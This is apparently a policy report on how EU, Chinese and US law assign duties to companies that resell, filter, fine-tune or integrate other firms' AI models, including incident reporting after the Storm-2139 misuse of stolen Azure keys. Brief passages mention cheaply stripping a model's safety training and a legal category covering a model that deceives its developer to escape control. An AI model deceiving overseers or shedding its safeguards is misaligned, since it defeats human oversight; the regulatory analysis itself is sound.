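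This reasoning works only if AWS is selling a model and not a system. Cloud companies rarely sell access to a model alone. Azure, for example, puts a filter around OpenAI's models and offers tools for building agents. The Act also recognises "general-purpose AI systems", which people can use directly or build into other systems, and a regulator could argue that a model packaged with a filter is one of these. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the Act does not make clear where a system with several components begins and ends, or which company then has the provider's duties.

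For now, whether they count as distributors makes little difference to most cloud providers, because a distributor's duties cover only high-risk systems, and general access to a model is not a high-risk use.

### Who is the provider of a model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it identifies a model's provider. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

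A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. It can do this through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app or a copy on a customer's own computers. Resellers that add the model to their catalogues later do not place it on the market again.

Hosting a model does not make a company its provider, even if the model first appears on that company's service. In the Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to another company's online repository is the provider. A cloud company that sets prices and bills customers does more than a repository, so the example does not cover every case. But the definition depends on who developed the model and whose name it carries. Grok is still xAI's model when Microsoft sells it, so xAI is probably the provider. If a cloud company paid a laboratory to build a model and sold it under its own brand,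 the cloud company would be the provider.

If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and an integrator builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission normally still treats the developer as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU market, both for the model itself and for products that use it. An integrator that sells such a product there anyway becomes the model's provider.

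This could be a serious problem for a small integrator, which would have to document how someone else trained the model and publish a summary of training data it had never seen. It should therefore check the developer's terms for an EU exclusion before it starts building. The guidelines do not cover a reseller that ignores the exclusion and sells access to the model alone in the EU, since their rule applies only to companies that build the model into a system.

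### The one-third test for modified models

An integrator can also become a model's provider by changing the model, if the Commission considers that the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). As a practical sign of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

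The guidelines give an approximate formula for the computing power used to train some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of calculations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The threshold is one third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. An integrator then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations, so the integrator would need roughly 33,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

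Developers often keep secret how much computation they used to train a model. If the integrator cannot find out or estimate this figure, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ calculations for most general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. In the example, the fixed threshold would be about 60 times lower, and therefore stricter, than one based on the actual figure, but the integrator's computation would still be far below it.

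The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects more to do so as companies spend more on modifying models. A company whose modification reaches it must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on the full safety duties for the modified version, including testing it, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

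Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original developer, even for changes it did not make. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes a likely exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name. MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's name for its retrained version of DeepSeek R1, might be an example.

It is also unclear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a cloud service. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor. A bank that uploads examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service never holds the weights, so it may not count as having modified the model.

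### Whether a filter can meet the test

Installing or removing a content filter counts as zero on the compute test. Installing one does not change the model's parameters, and a company that trains its own classifier, even at great expense, has not trained the model behind it. Removing a filter requires no training.

The compute test is only an indication, so a regulator could still apply the underlying condition. The Commission's approach to a related question suggests that removing a filter against questions about bioweapons would not meet that condition, although someone might argue that it greatly increases the model's systemic risk. The Commission does not let developers escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to their safeguards, because it considers that the model still poses the risk. By the same logic, an intermediary that removes a filter does not change the model.

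The position of a company that retrains a model to stop refusing requests is less clear. This retraining can take very little computing power, far below the one-third threshold, but it changes the model itself and may make it much more dangerous. The Commission could decide that this meets the underlying condition, but its guidelines do not discuss the case.

Filters have a clearer legal effect on finished products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act, bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them without significant technical changes, and the provider has not installed reasonable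 and adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection.

An integrator that sells an image generator and switches off its filter could break the law without modifying the model. For a large company, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The safeguards in the product have to work in practice, whoever supplies them, so the integrator does not necessarily have to build its own filter.

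### What a developer must tell integrators

An integrator needs to know something about a model before it can build a safe product on it. The Act requires model providers to give this information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, without waiting for them to ask. According to the European Commission, it includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable use policy;
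- its architecture, its parameters and the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools that integrators need;
- the type and origin of the training and testing data, and how the developer selected it.

The developer has to keep this information up to date. Developers of open-source models are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

The list does not include the model's safety test results. Developers must record test results in separate documents, which they give to the authorities on request. A toymaker therefore has no general right to learn how often a model's refusals fail in long conversations, though this information would have been useful to Kumma's maker. It is also unclear whether developers must describe classifiers they run outside the model, since the duty concerns the model.

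An integrator can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if a developer breaches its duties under the Act. The Act gives this right only to downstream providers, so a reseller that only sells model access cannot use it. The Act also does not require such a reseller to pass the developer's documents on to its customers.

### Articles 24 to 26 and high-risk systems

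Most of the Act's detailed duties for products apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Under Article 24, before selling a high-risk system, a distributor must check that it carries the CE mark (the maker's declaration that the product meets EU rules) and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions. It must also check that the provider and any importer have put their names on the product and that the provider has a quality management system. If the distributor has reason to think that the system breaks the rules, it must not sell the system until it complies. These checks mostly concern paperwork,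 and the distributor does not have to test safety filters itself.

Importers have to look more closely at the provider's work. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Importers / Distributors / Authorized Representatives of High-risk AI systems* (2024), they must verify that the provider has completed the required conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 25 sets out when a distributor, an importer, a deployer or any other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this "role transformation". It happens when a company does one of the following:

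- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the result is still high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not anticipate and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its purpose. The definition has no compute threshold, so a filter could qualify even though adding it would not make anyone the provider of the model. Suppose a reseller adds a filter to a recruitment tool, and the filter wrongly blocks more CVs in some languages than in others. The tool may no longer meet the Act's requirements on accuracy or bias, and the reseller may have become its provider. A reseller that removed a protection against manipulated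 CVs could also become the tool's provider.

When a new company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider stops being responsible for that system but must help its successor. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. It can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating in advance that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives many sellers of general-purpose products a reason to include this prohibition in their terms.

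The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each company that supplies a part of it, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies that these agreements must cover. A filter from an outside security company would also be covered, as a tool, service or component. A recruitment company could therefore use the agreement to get the safety test results that the general documentation leaves out.

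Open-source tools are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, but open-source general-purpose models are not. An integrator that has downloaded a model may therefore need an agreement with a developer that does not know it exists. American contractors made a similar complaint about GSA's clause. A standard licence is a kind of written agreement, but it is unlikely to commit the developer to providing technical help. The Omnibus also added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the duties on handover and written agreements.

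Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, watch for problems and assign competent people to oversee the system. They must also keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months. This duty still applies under zero data retention, so a company with that arrangement needs logs of its own. Employers must also tell their workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

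### Four companies and their roles

The table shows how the Act would probably classify four intermediaries that use or sell another company's model. None of them becomes the model's provider as long as the developer has not excluded the EU.

| Company | Probable role | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud selling bare model access | None of the listed roles | No duty to check the developer |
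| Gateway with its own content filter | Provider of the filter, as an AI system | Few duties unless it serves a high-risk system |
| Bank with an internal assistant | Provider and deployer of a system | High-risk duties only if the purpose changes |
| Firm selling a rebranded recruitment tool | Provider of a high-risk system | Full product duties from December 2027 |

A gateway that only forwards requests is in much the same position as a cloud platform. But a classifier that decides whether a prompt is safe probably fits the Act's broad definition of an AI system, so a gateway that sells one would be its provider. Routing can also create compliance problems for the gateway's customers. If a recruitment tool's gateway sends a request to a different model after the first one refuses, the tool's provider needs to have covered both models in its conformity assessment, or the switch could be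 a substantial modification.

The bank becomes a provider because the Act's definition of a provider covers putting a system into service for one's own use. If it bought a finished assistant and used it under the seller's name, it would only be a deployer. An assistant that summarises complaints is not high-risk. If the bank starts using it to decide who gets a loan, it has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

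Staff could also cause the change without any decision by the bank, for example if managers paste CVs into the assistant and ask it to rank them. A rule against this and a filter that detects CVs would help protect applicants and help the bank show that ranking them is not the assistant's purpose.

The recruitment firm has the most duties, even if it changes only the logo. It will need a risk management system, technical documentation, a completed conformity assessment and an entry in an EU database. Its contract can leave some of these tasks with the original maker. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also cover linked AI agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so the firm cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents that are each harmless. The employer that uses the tool is a deployer with its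 own duties.

### Which duties apply now

Duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

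The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Articles 24 to 26, so a firm that rebrands a recruitment tool today does not yet have a provider's high-risk duties.

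If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties for its category take effect, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption for existing systems gives firms a reason to launch early, but it may be hard to keep for a system built on another company's model. Developers regularly retire old models, and an integrator forced to move to a new one might then have to comply in full.

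In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the European regulation think tank CERRE, reported that the Commission's AI Office was developing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification. These guidelines could settle some of the unclear cases involving filters and routing.

Some duties for integrators started on time. Since August 2026, the provider of a chatbot has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Systems on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

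Different authorities supervise different companies in the same supply chain. The AI Office supervises the models and most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities generally supervise systems that other companies build. If a French company's product built on an OpenAI model causes harm, a French authority would usually investigate the product, and the AI Office would deal with the model.

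### Whether the law should cover more downstream developers

The Commission's high threshold leaves almost all companies that adapt models outside the rules for model providers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examined this choice in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a few months before the guidelines appeared. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model by fine-tuning it, building software around it to extend what it can do, or using other techniques. They exclude companies that use a model as it is.

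Their case for regulation is that these companies can make a model more dangerous, either by improving its abilities or by weakening its safeguards. They can do this without intending harm, since an improvement made for a legitimate purpose can also help a criminal. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and a customer undoes that training, rules that apply only to the developer have failed. The developer also cannot predict every change its customers will make.

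There are good arguments against regulating these companies directly. The companies range from individuals to large corporations and are spread around the world, so one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all, and small companies would find it hardest to comply. Many of the companies know too little about the underlying model to judge how a change affects its risks. Their work also benefits society, because a model developer is unlikely to know enough about fields such as medicine and law to adapt its model to each of them.

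Williams and colleagues compare regulating downstream developers directly with two alternatives. Lawmakers could make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications, for example by limiting what customers may change. This would involve far fewer companies, but developers might restrict harmless changes too, and a regulator would have no direct power over a customer that got around the limits. Lawmakers could also publish voluntary guidance or clarify who pays when a modified model causes harm, without passing new rules. Williams and colleagues doubt this would be enough. They recommend guidance for everyone and duties for the original developers, with targeted rules for downstream developers that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

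The EU's approach is close to the one Williams and colleagues propose, except in how it decides which downstream developers to regulate. Williams and colleagues would look at risk, while the Commission looks mainly at computing power. A company can measure computing power in advance and a regulator can check it, but it is a poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous. For example, Williams and colleagues cite a study on cheaply removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change a model's risks. This suggests that the Commission expects developers to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

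That is a reasonable expectation when the developer keeps the weights, because it can check customers' fine-tuning data, test the result and refuse to run it. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can foresee that someone will remove the refusals but cannot stop them. This is where rules for the company that modifies the model would be most useful, and where the one-third test is least likely to cover that company. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* cites earlier work in which Holtman and Chin raised the possibility that no one is responsible under the Act for some modified models.

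Rules about modification would still not cover many of the problems that integrators cause. There is no sign that FoloToy retrained GPT-4o before selling its toy bear, Kumma, and the bear's main failing was a lack of safeguards for children. In the EU, AI in a toy can count as high-risk if, among other conditions, the law requires an outside body to assess the toy, but the duties for such high-risk AI begin only in August 2028.

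## China's rules for services built on another company's model

In China, a company that builds a public chatbot on another company's model has legal duties over what the chatbot writes, even if it did not help train the model. China adopted its rules in 2023, while the EU has postponed most of its detailed duties for AI products. A company that uses an approved model without changing it can register its product with a local office instead of going through a full national review. It still needs its own filters, which must cover political speech as well as pornography and the promotion of terrorism.

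### Who counts as a provider

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. According to the Library of Congress (2023), Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide services, including through a programmable interface, which lets one company's software call another's.

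The definition's mention of interfaces most obviously describes a developer that sells access to its model. An integrator that buys this access also fits the definition, because it uses the technology to provide a service. The law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that a company could count as a provider if it called another company's model or merely put a new wrapper around a finished AI product. Two companies can therefore both count as providers of the same answer, whereas EU rules distinguish the provider of a model from the provider of a system.

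Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China, so they would normally not cover a bank's assistant for its own staff. A company that sells only to businesses may still count as serving the public. In Han Kun's example, a business buys customer-service software from such a company and uses it to answer the public. A company whose "test version" has many users may also count as serving the public. Article 20 extends the rules to foreign services offered to the public in China.

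A cloud platform that sells access to a bare model could also be a provider under China's rules if its customers serve the public, though the same platform may have no role under the EU AI Act.

Several duties in the measures apply regardless of who trained the model. Bit Wise explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that chatbots' output must reflect "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of political and moral principles. Article 4 also forbids harm to people's health, reputation or privacy, and requires effective steps to make services more transparent and their content more accurate.

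### Filing and registration

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need government approval, through either filing or registration. A company that offers its own model must go through filing. According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office examines the documents and tests the service before the national regulator reviews it again. An app that directly calls a filed model needs only registration, which the local office handles.

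By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds. Products registered in May and June 2026 included the ride-hailing company Didi's customer-service assistant, a NetEase dictionary and a hospital's app.

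Many other products probably operate without approval. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reported in July that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. The campaign targeted missing filings and registrations, among other violations, but the total does not show how many products had that problem.

An app already in use must display the underlying model's name and its filing or launch number, prominently or on the product's details page. Beijing's notice, which Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reproduces, also reminds companies to label AI-generated content.

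Such a rule could have helped customers find out which model the Kumma bear was using after it returned to sale. The Chinese regulator publishes a list of filed models, so a customer can check that the number exists and belongs to the named model. A dishonest company could still display the number of one model and run a different one.

An integrator that changes the model can lose access to the simpler route. In *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, Sabio (2026) writes that fine-tuning a model, or running an open-source model independently, will generally require full filing, while writing a system prompt or designing a new interface usually will not. It is less clear whether giving an unchanged model a database to search requires full filing, and Sabio advises asking the local office first. Sabio's employer, a consultancy that sells help with registration, has a reason to stress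 the difficulties.

An app that calls a foreign model not filed in China normally cannot use registration either. The 2024 technical standard required services built on a third party's model to use a filed one. The 2025 version omits that requirement, but registration still depends on using a filed model.

### The standard's numbers

The interim measures set the duties, and a technical standard describes how to test whether a service meets them. China's cybersecurity standards committee released the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024 and 2026). The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, but one of its stated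 purposes is to support filing and registration, so companies that want approval have good reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The rest include leaked trade secrets, invasions of privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The list does not name malware or biological weapons, which are central to Anthropic's safeguards for its strongest models. The 2024 version mentioned them separately as dangers that providers should watch for.

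The 2025 version suggests four collections of material for building and testing safeguards:

| Collection | Minimum size | Updates | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000 | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test for unsafe content | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Monthly | At most 5% refused |

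The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each of the first eight risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the company chooses how to distribute the other 7,500.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the collection of 2,000 and at least 300 from each collection of 500. In a sample of 300 questions that a model should answer, it can refuse no more than 15, or 5%. A model that would refuse 7% of such questions in the long run would still pass by chance about one time in ten.

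Without the limit on refusals, a developer could make a model look safe by having it avoid every sensitive subject. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and subjects such as gender and health. A model that refused all political questions could fail this test. The original DeepSeek R1 refused many such questions. A model's answers must also avoid the 31 risks, so it has to discuss politics in a way the authorities accept.

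The 5% limit is not comparable with the wrongful-block rates that researchers measured on real traffic, because these questions deliberately concern sensitive subjects. The standard also has each provider build its own collection of questions, so the limit is a weak check if a company writes easy ones.

In 2024 these figures were in the main text, where the collection sizes were recommendations and the pass marks were requirements. The 2025 version keeps the 90% requirement in the main text but moves the others to an appendix marked "for reference". It also relaxes the rule on suspending users. The 2024 version set the threshold at three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in a day, while the 2025 version lets each company choose and announce its own. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update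 their models quickly.

### Which duties an integrator can meet

The requirements in both versions apply to the "service provider", which can mean a developer or an integrator, and neither version divides them between the two. An integrator that calls a filed model can meet some requirements itself but has to rely on the developer for others.

Only the developer can check the training data, which the integrator may never see. Integrators that register largely don't have to account for that data, and Guangzhou's guide also exempts them from submitting a safety assessment report.

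Meeting the 90% requirement also depends mainly on the developer, because it applies to what the standard calls "original content that is directly output by the model", before any other processing. An integrator could test the model and adjust its system prompt, but adding a filter would not improve the score. The refusal tests also measure the model's behaviour. If testers apply them to the model alone, they will miss harmless questions that the integrator's keyword list blocks.

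The standard requires integrators, as service providers, to detect illegal and unhealthy prompts using keywords, classifiers or other means, and to suspend users who persist. They also need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and a way for the public to complain. Sabio adds checks on the model's answers and warns that relying on the developer's filters alone is a common reason for delays in registration. Local offices set their own lists of documents, so the exact requirements vary.

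Guangzhou's guide confirms that registrants have to show their safeguards. For both filing and registration, it lists blocked keywords, test questions and two kinds of test account, with and without the company's added moderation. An official can ask both accounts the same question to see what the added layer changes. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison for Azure's filter, but few customers in other countries have to let a regulator make one. When the service calls another company's model, the account without added moderation may still include the developer's own filters, so the comparison shows only what the integrator has added.

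A model that runs on a phone can work without a connection to a cloud filter, so the standard requires the phone to carry a security module that checks the model's answers with a keyword list or similar technology. The module gets new keywords when the phone is online and keeps safety logs, which the phone must be able to upload or export. Three of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October used models that run on the phone. The module provides a safeguard when there is no cloud filter, but it also puts a monitoring system on a device its owner may regard as private.

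### What the system gains and costs

China's approach makes it easier to find a company to hold responsible. An integrator is itself a provider, so it cannot answer a complaint by saying that the developer trained the model. The Kumma case suggests that the integrator is often the right company to complain to. For example, the standard requires services suitable for children to let guardians set measures against overuse, such as time limits.

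The developer remains responsible for its own filed service, but the definition of a provider does not settle how the two companies share the blame. If a filed model gives a banned answer through a small travel app, the app's maker could show that it had a keyword list and had tested the model, but it could not examine the training that produced the answer. The developer might reply that the app's instructions or documents caused it.

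A small firm also has limited information for judging a model before buying access. The standard requires a company that sells access through an interface to describe the model's limitations and summarise how it works. The summary does not have to include test results, and EU integrators have no general right to see those either. Sabio recommends a contract that requires the developer to help answer regulators' questions and give notice of changes. A large customer may get these terms, but a start-up may have to accept whatever the developer offers.

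Keeping the filters up to date is another fixed cost. A firm with three employees that follows the standard's figures needs as long a keyword list as a firm with three thousand, and has to update it just as often. Buying a list might be sensible, but if many small firms buy the same one, their filters will all miss the same things.

If Sabio is right about fine-tuning, requiring full filing for modified models would cover someone who removed a model's refusals, even if doing so took far less computing than the EU's threshold. It would also cover a toymaker that fine-tuned a model to be more careful with small children. The toymaker could avoid the longer review by adding a filter and leaving the model unchanged, even if retraining would make the toy safer.

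The most serious drawback is political censorship. In its introduction to the 2024 standard, CSET distinguishes widely recognised risks, such as copyright infringement and leaks of personal data, from rules on discussing China's political system and history. CSET's introduction to a related draft on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, says more directly that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that portrays China unfavourably.

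An integrator that wants to protect users from fraud or violent content cannot register a filter for those harms alone. It must also help enforce political limits, some as vague as "harming the national image". A cautious company is likely to block more than the rules require, because officials may punish it for one banned answer, while a wrongly blocked question usually just annoys a customer. The keyword minimums add to this pressure, since they are twice as high for each risk in the first group as for each kind of discrimination.

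The registration system could work without the political rules. Another country could require integrators to name their model, publicly display a registration number and give regulators test accounts with and without the added filter, but use a list of harms that doesn't include political criticism. It would still have to decide how responsible a small firm should be for a model the firm cannot inspect.

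## Who must report an incident, traced through a case on Azure OpenAI

A public register like China's shows which company runs a service, but regulators also need to know when someone uses it to cause harm. Most of the new AI reporting duties in the EU and the US fall on the model's developer, whose deadline starts only when it learns of the incident. A reseller or an integrator may learn first, and usually no law requires it to tell the developer. In July 2024 Microsoft found that a group was using stolen Azure keys to make sexual images with OpenAI's models. The public learned of this almost six months later, through a lawsuit Microsoft had filed.

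### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen customer keys

The group used API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a service, to generate illicit content through Azure OpenAI. Microsoft investigated and concluded that someone had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident, for example in code they share online.

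Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, and users made the images, many of which were sexual and showed celebrities. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. One person told Microsoft's lawyers by email that a service connected with the group had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email but did not confirm the number.

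Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists the laws Microsoft relied on, including statutes on computer fraud, copyright and racketeering. The complaint stayed secret until January 2025. By then a judge had let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the operation and led some members to blame each other in messages to the company's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

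In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. The company was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries. It is unclear how the lawsuit ended or whether anyone faced criminal charges.

Microsoft said a good deal about the group but little about the scale of the abuse. In its February announcement, it did not say how many images were made, how many customers lost keys, or whether it had told OpenAI. It left the images and prompts out of its court filings to keep them from spreading, and it did not name the celebrities. OpenAI does not receive prompts from Azure, so its knowledge of the abuse probably depended on what Microsoft chose to tell it.

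The lawsuit gave Microsoft control of the website, which a report to a regulator could not have done. But it came almost five months after the discovery, and Microsoft decided what to reveal. Microsoft also has a Digital Crimes Unit that investigates and sues criminals. A software company with 30 employees that found the same abuse might cancel the stolen keys and tell nobody.

### The EU's deadlines for model developers

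*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act covers the developers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The article does not set a number of days. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, gives these limits for the first report:

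- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The time runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough, even without proof that the model caused it. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

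The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events. The developer must later explain the cause, including the prompts involved and any safeguards that failed. If a cloud platform holds the prompts, the developer can't do this alone. The code allows a developer to record that it lacks some of the information. According to its preamble, evidence of an incident is often spread across several places and may disappear before the developer hears of the incident.

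Developers that sign the code must look for incidents themselves, in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media. They must also make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities. The code does not oblige an integrator to send a report. The same is true of a reseller, unless it is the provider of the model under the AI Act.

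These rules might not have covered the Storm-2139 case even if they had applied in 2024. Sexual images of a real person could cause serious mental harm, which must be reported within fifteen days. But an image generator such as OpenAI's DALL-E, which the group used, may not count as one of the most advanced models. The five-day limit for reporting breaches would probably not apply either, because the group used stolen keys to reach the model, and the model did not help anyone steal them.

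### Article 73 and high-risk products

Integrators have their own reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act only if they provide a high-risk system. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, they must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights under EU law. A company can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

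The time limit for reporting under Article 73 can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the system's provider immediately. If an employer notices that a recruitment tool has been rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, it must tell the company that sells the tool, which must then tell the authorities. Neither article requires anyone to tell the developer of the model inside the tool. National authorities must pass each report to the Commission immediately, so the Commission's AI Office could hear about an incident before the developer does.

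The integrator must also investigate and correct the problem. If the investigation would change the system in a way that could hide the cause, such as by replacing a filter, the integrator must tell the authorities first.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect yet because the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Even once those rules apply, a company that only resells access to a model would not have to report incidents under Article 73.

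### State laws in the United States

Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report "breakouts", in which an AI agent escapes its test environment. Three states have passed laws on serious AI incidents more generally.

California's SB 53 requires the developer of a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

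New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. The governor signed changes on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's and let the state's financial regulator write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois will also introduce a 72-hour limit at the beginning of 2027.

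All three states use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Making sexual images with a stolen key and most online fraud would be very unlikely to qualify.

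These laws apply to a developer's own models. Microsoft also develops AI models, but even if one of them were covered, Microsoft would not have to report an incident involving OpenAI's models. An integrator that only builds on other companies' models has no duty to report. The states also exclude from "catastrophic risk" any harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer might invoke this exclusion by arguing that an integrator's software caused the harm.

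When New York's governor signed the original law, she accepted that a developer may know little about what other companies do with its model. An agreement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unrelated company has modified. This is fair to the developer, but the company that modified the model still doesn't have to supply the missing facts.

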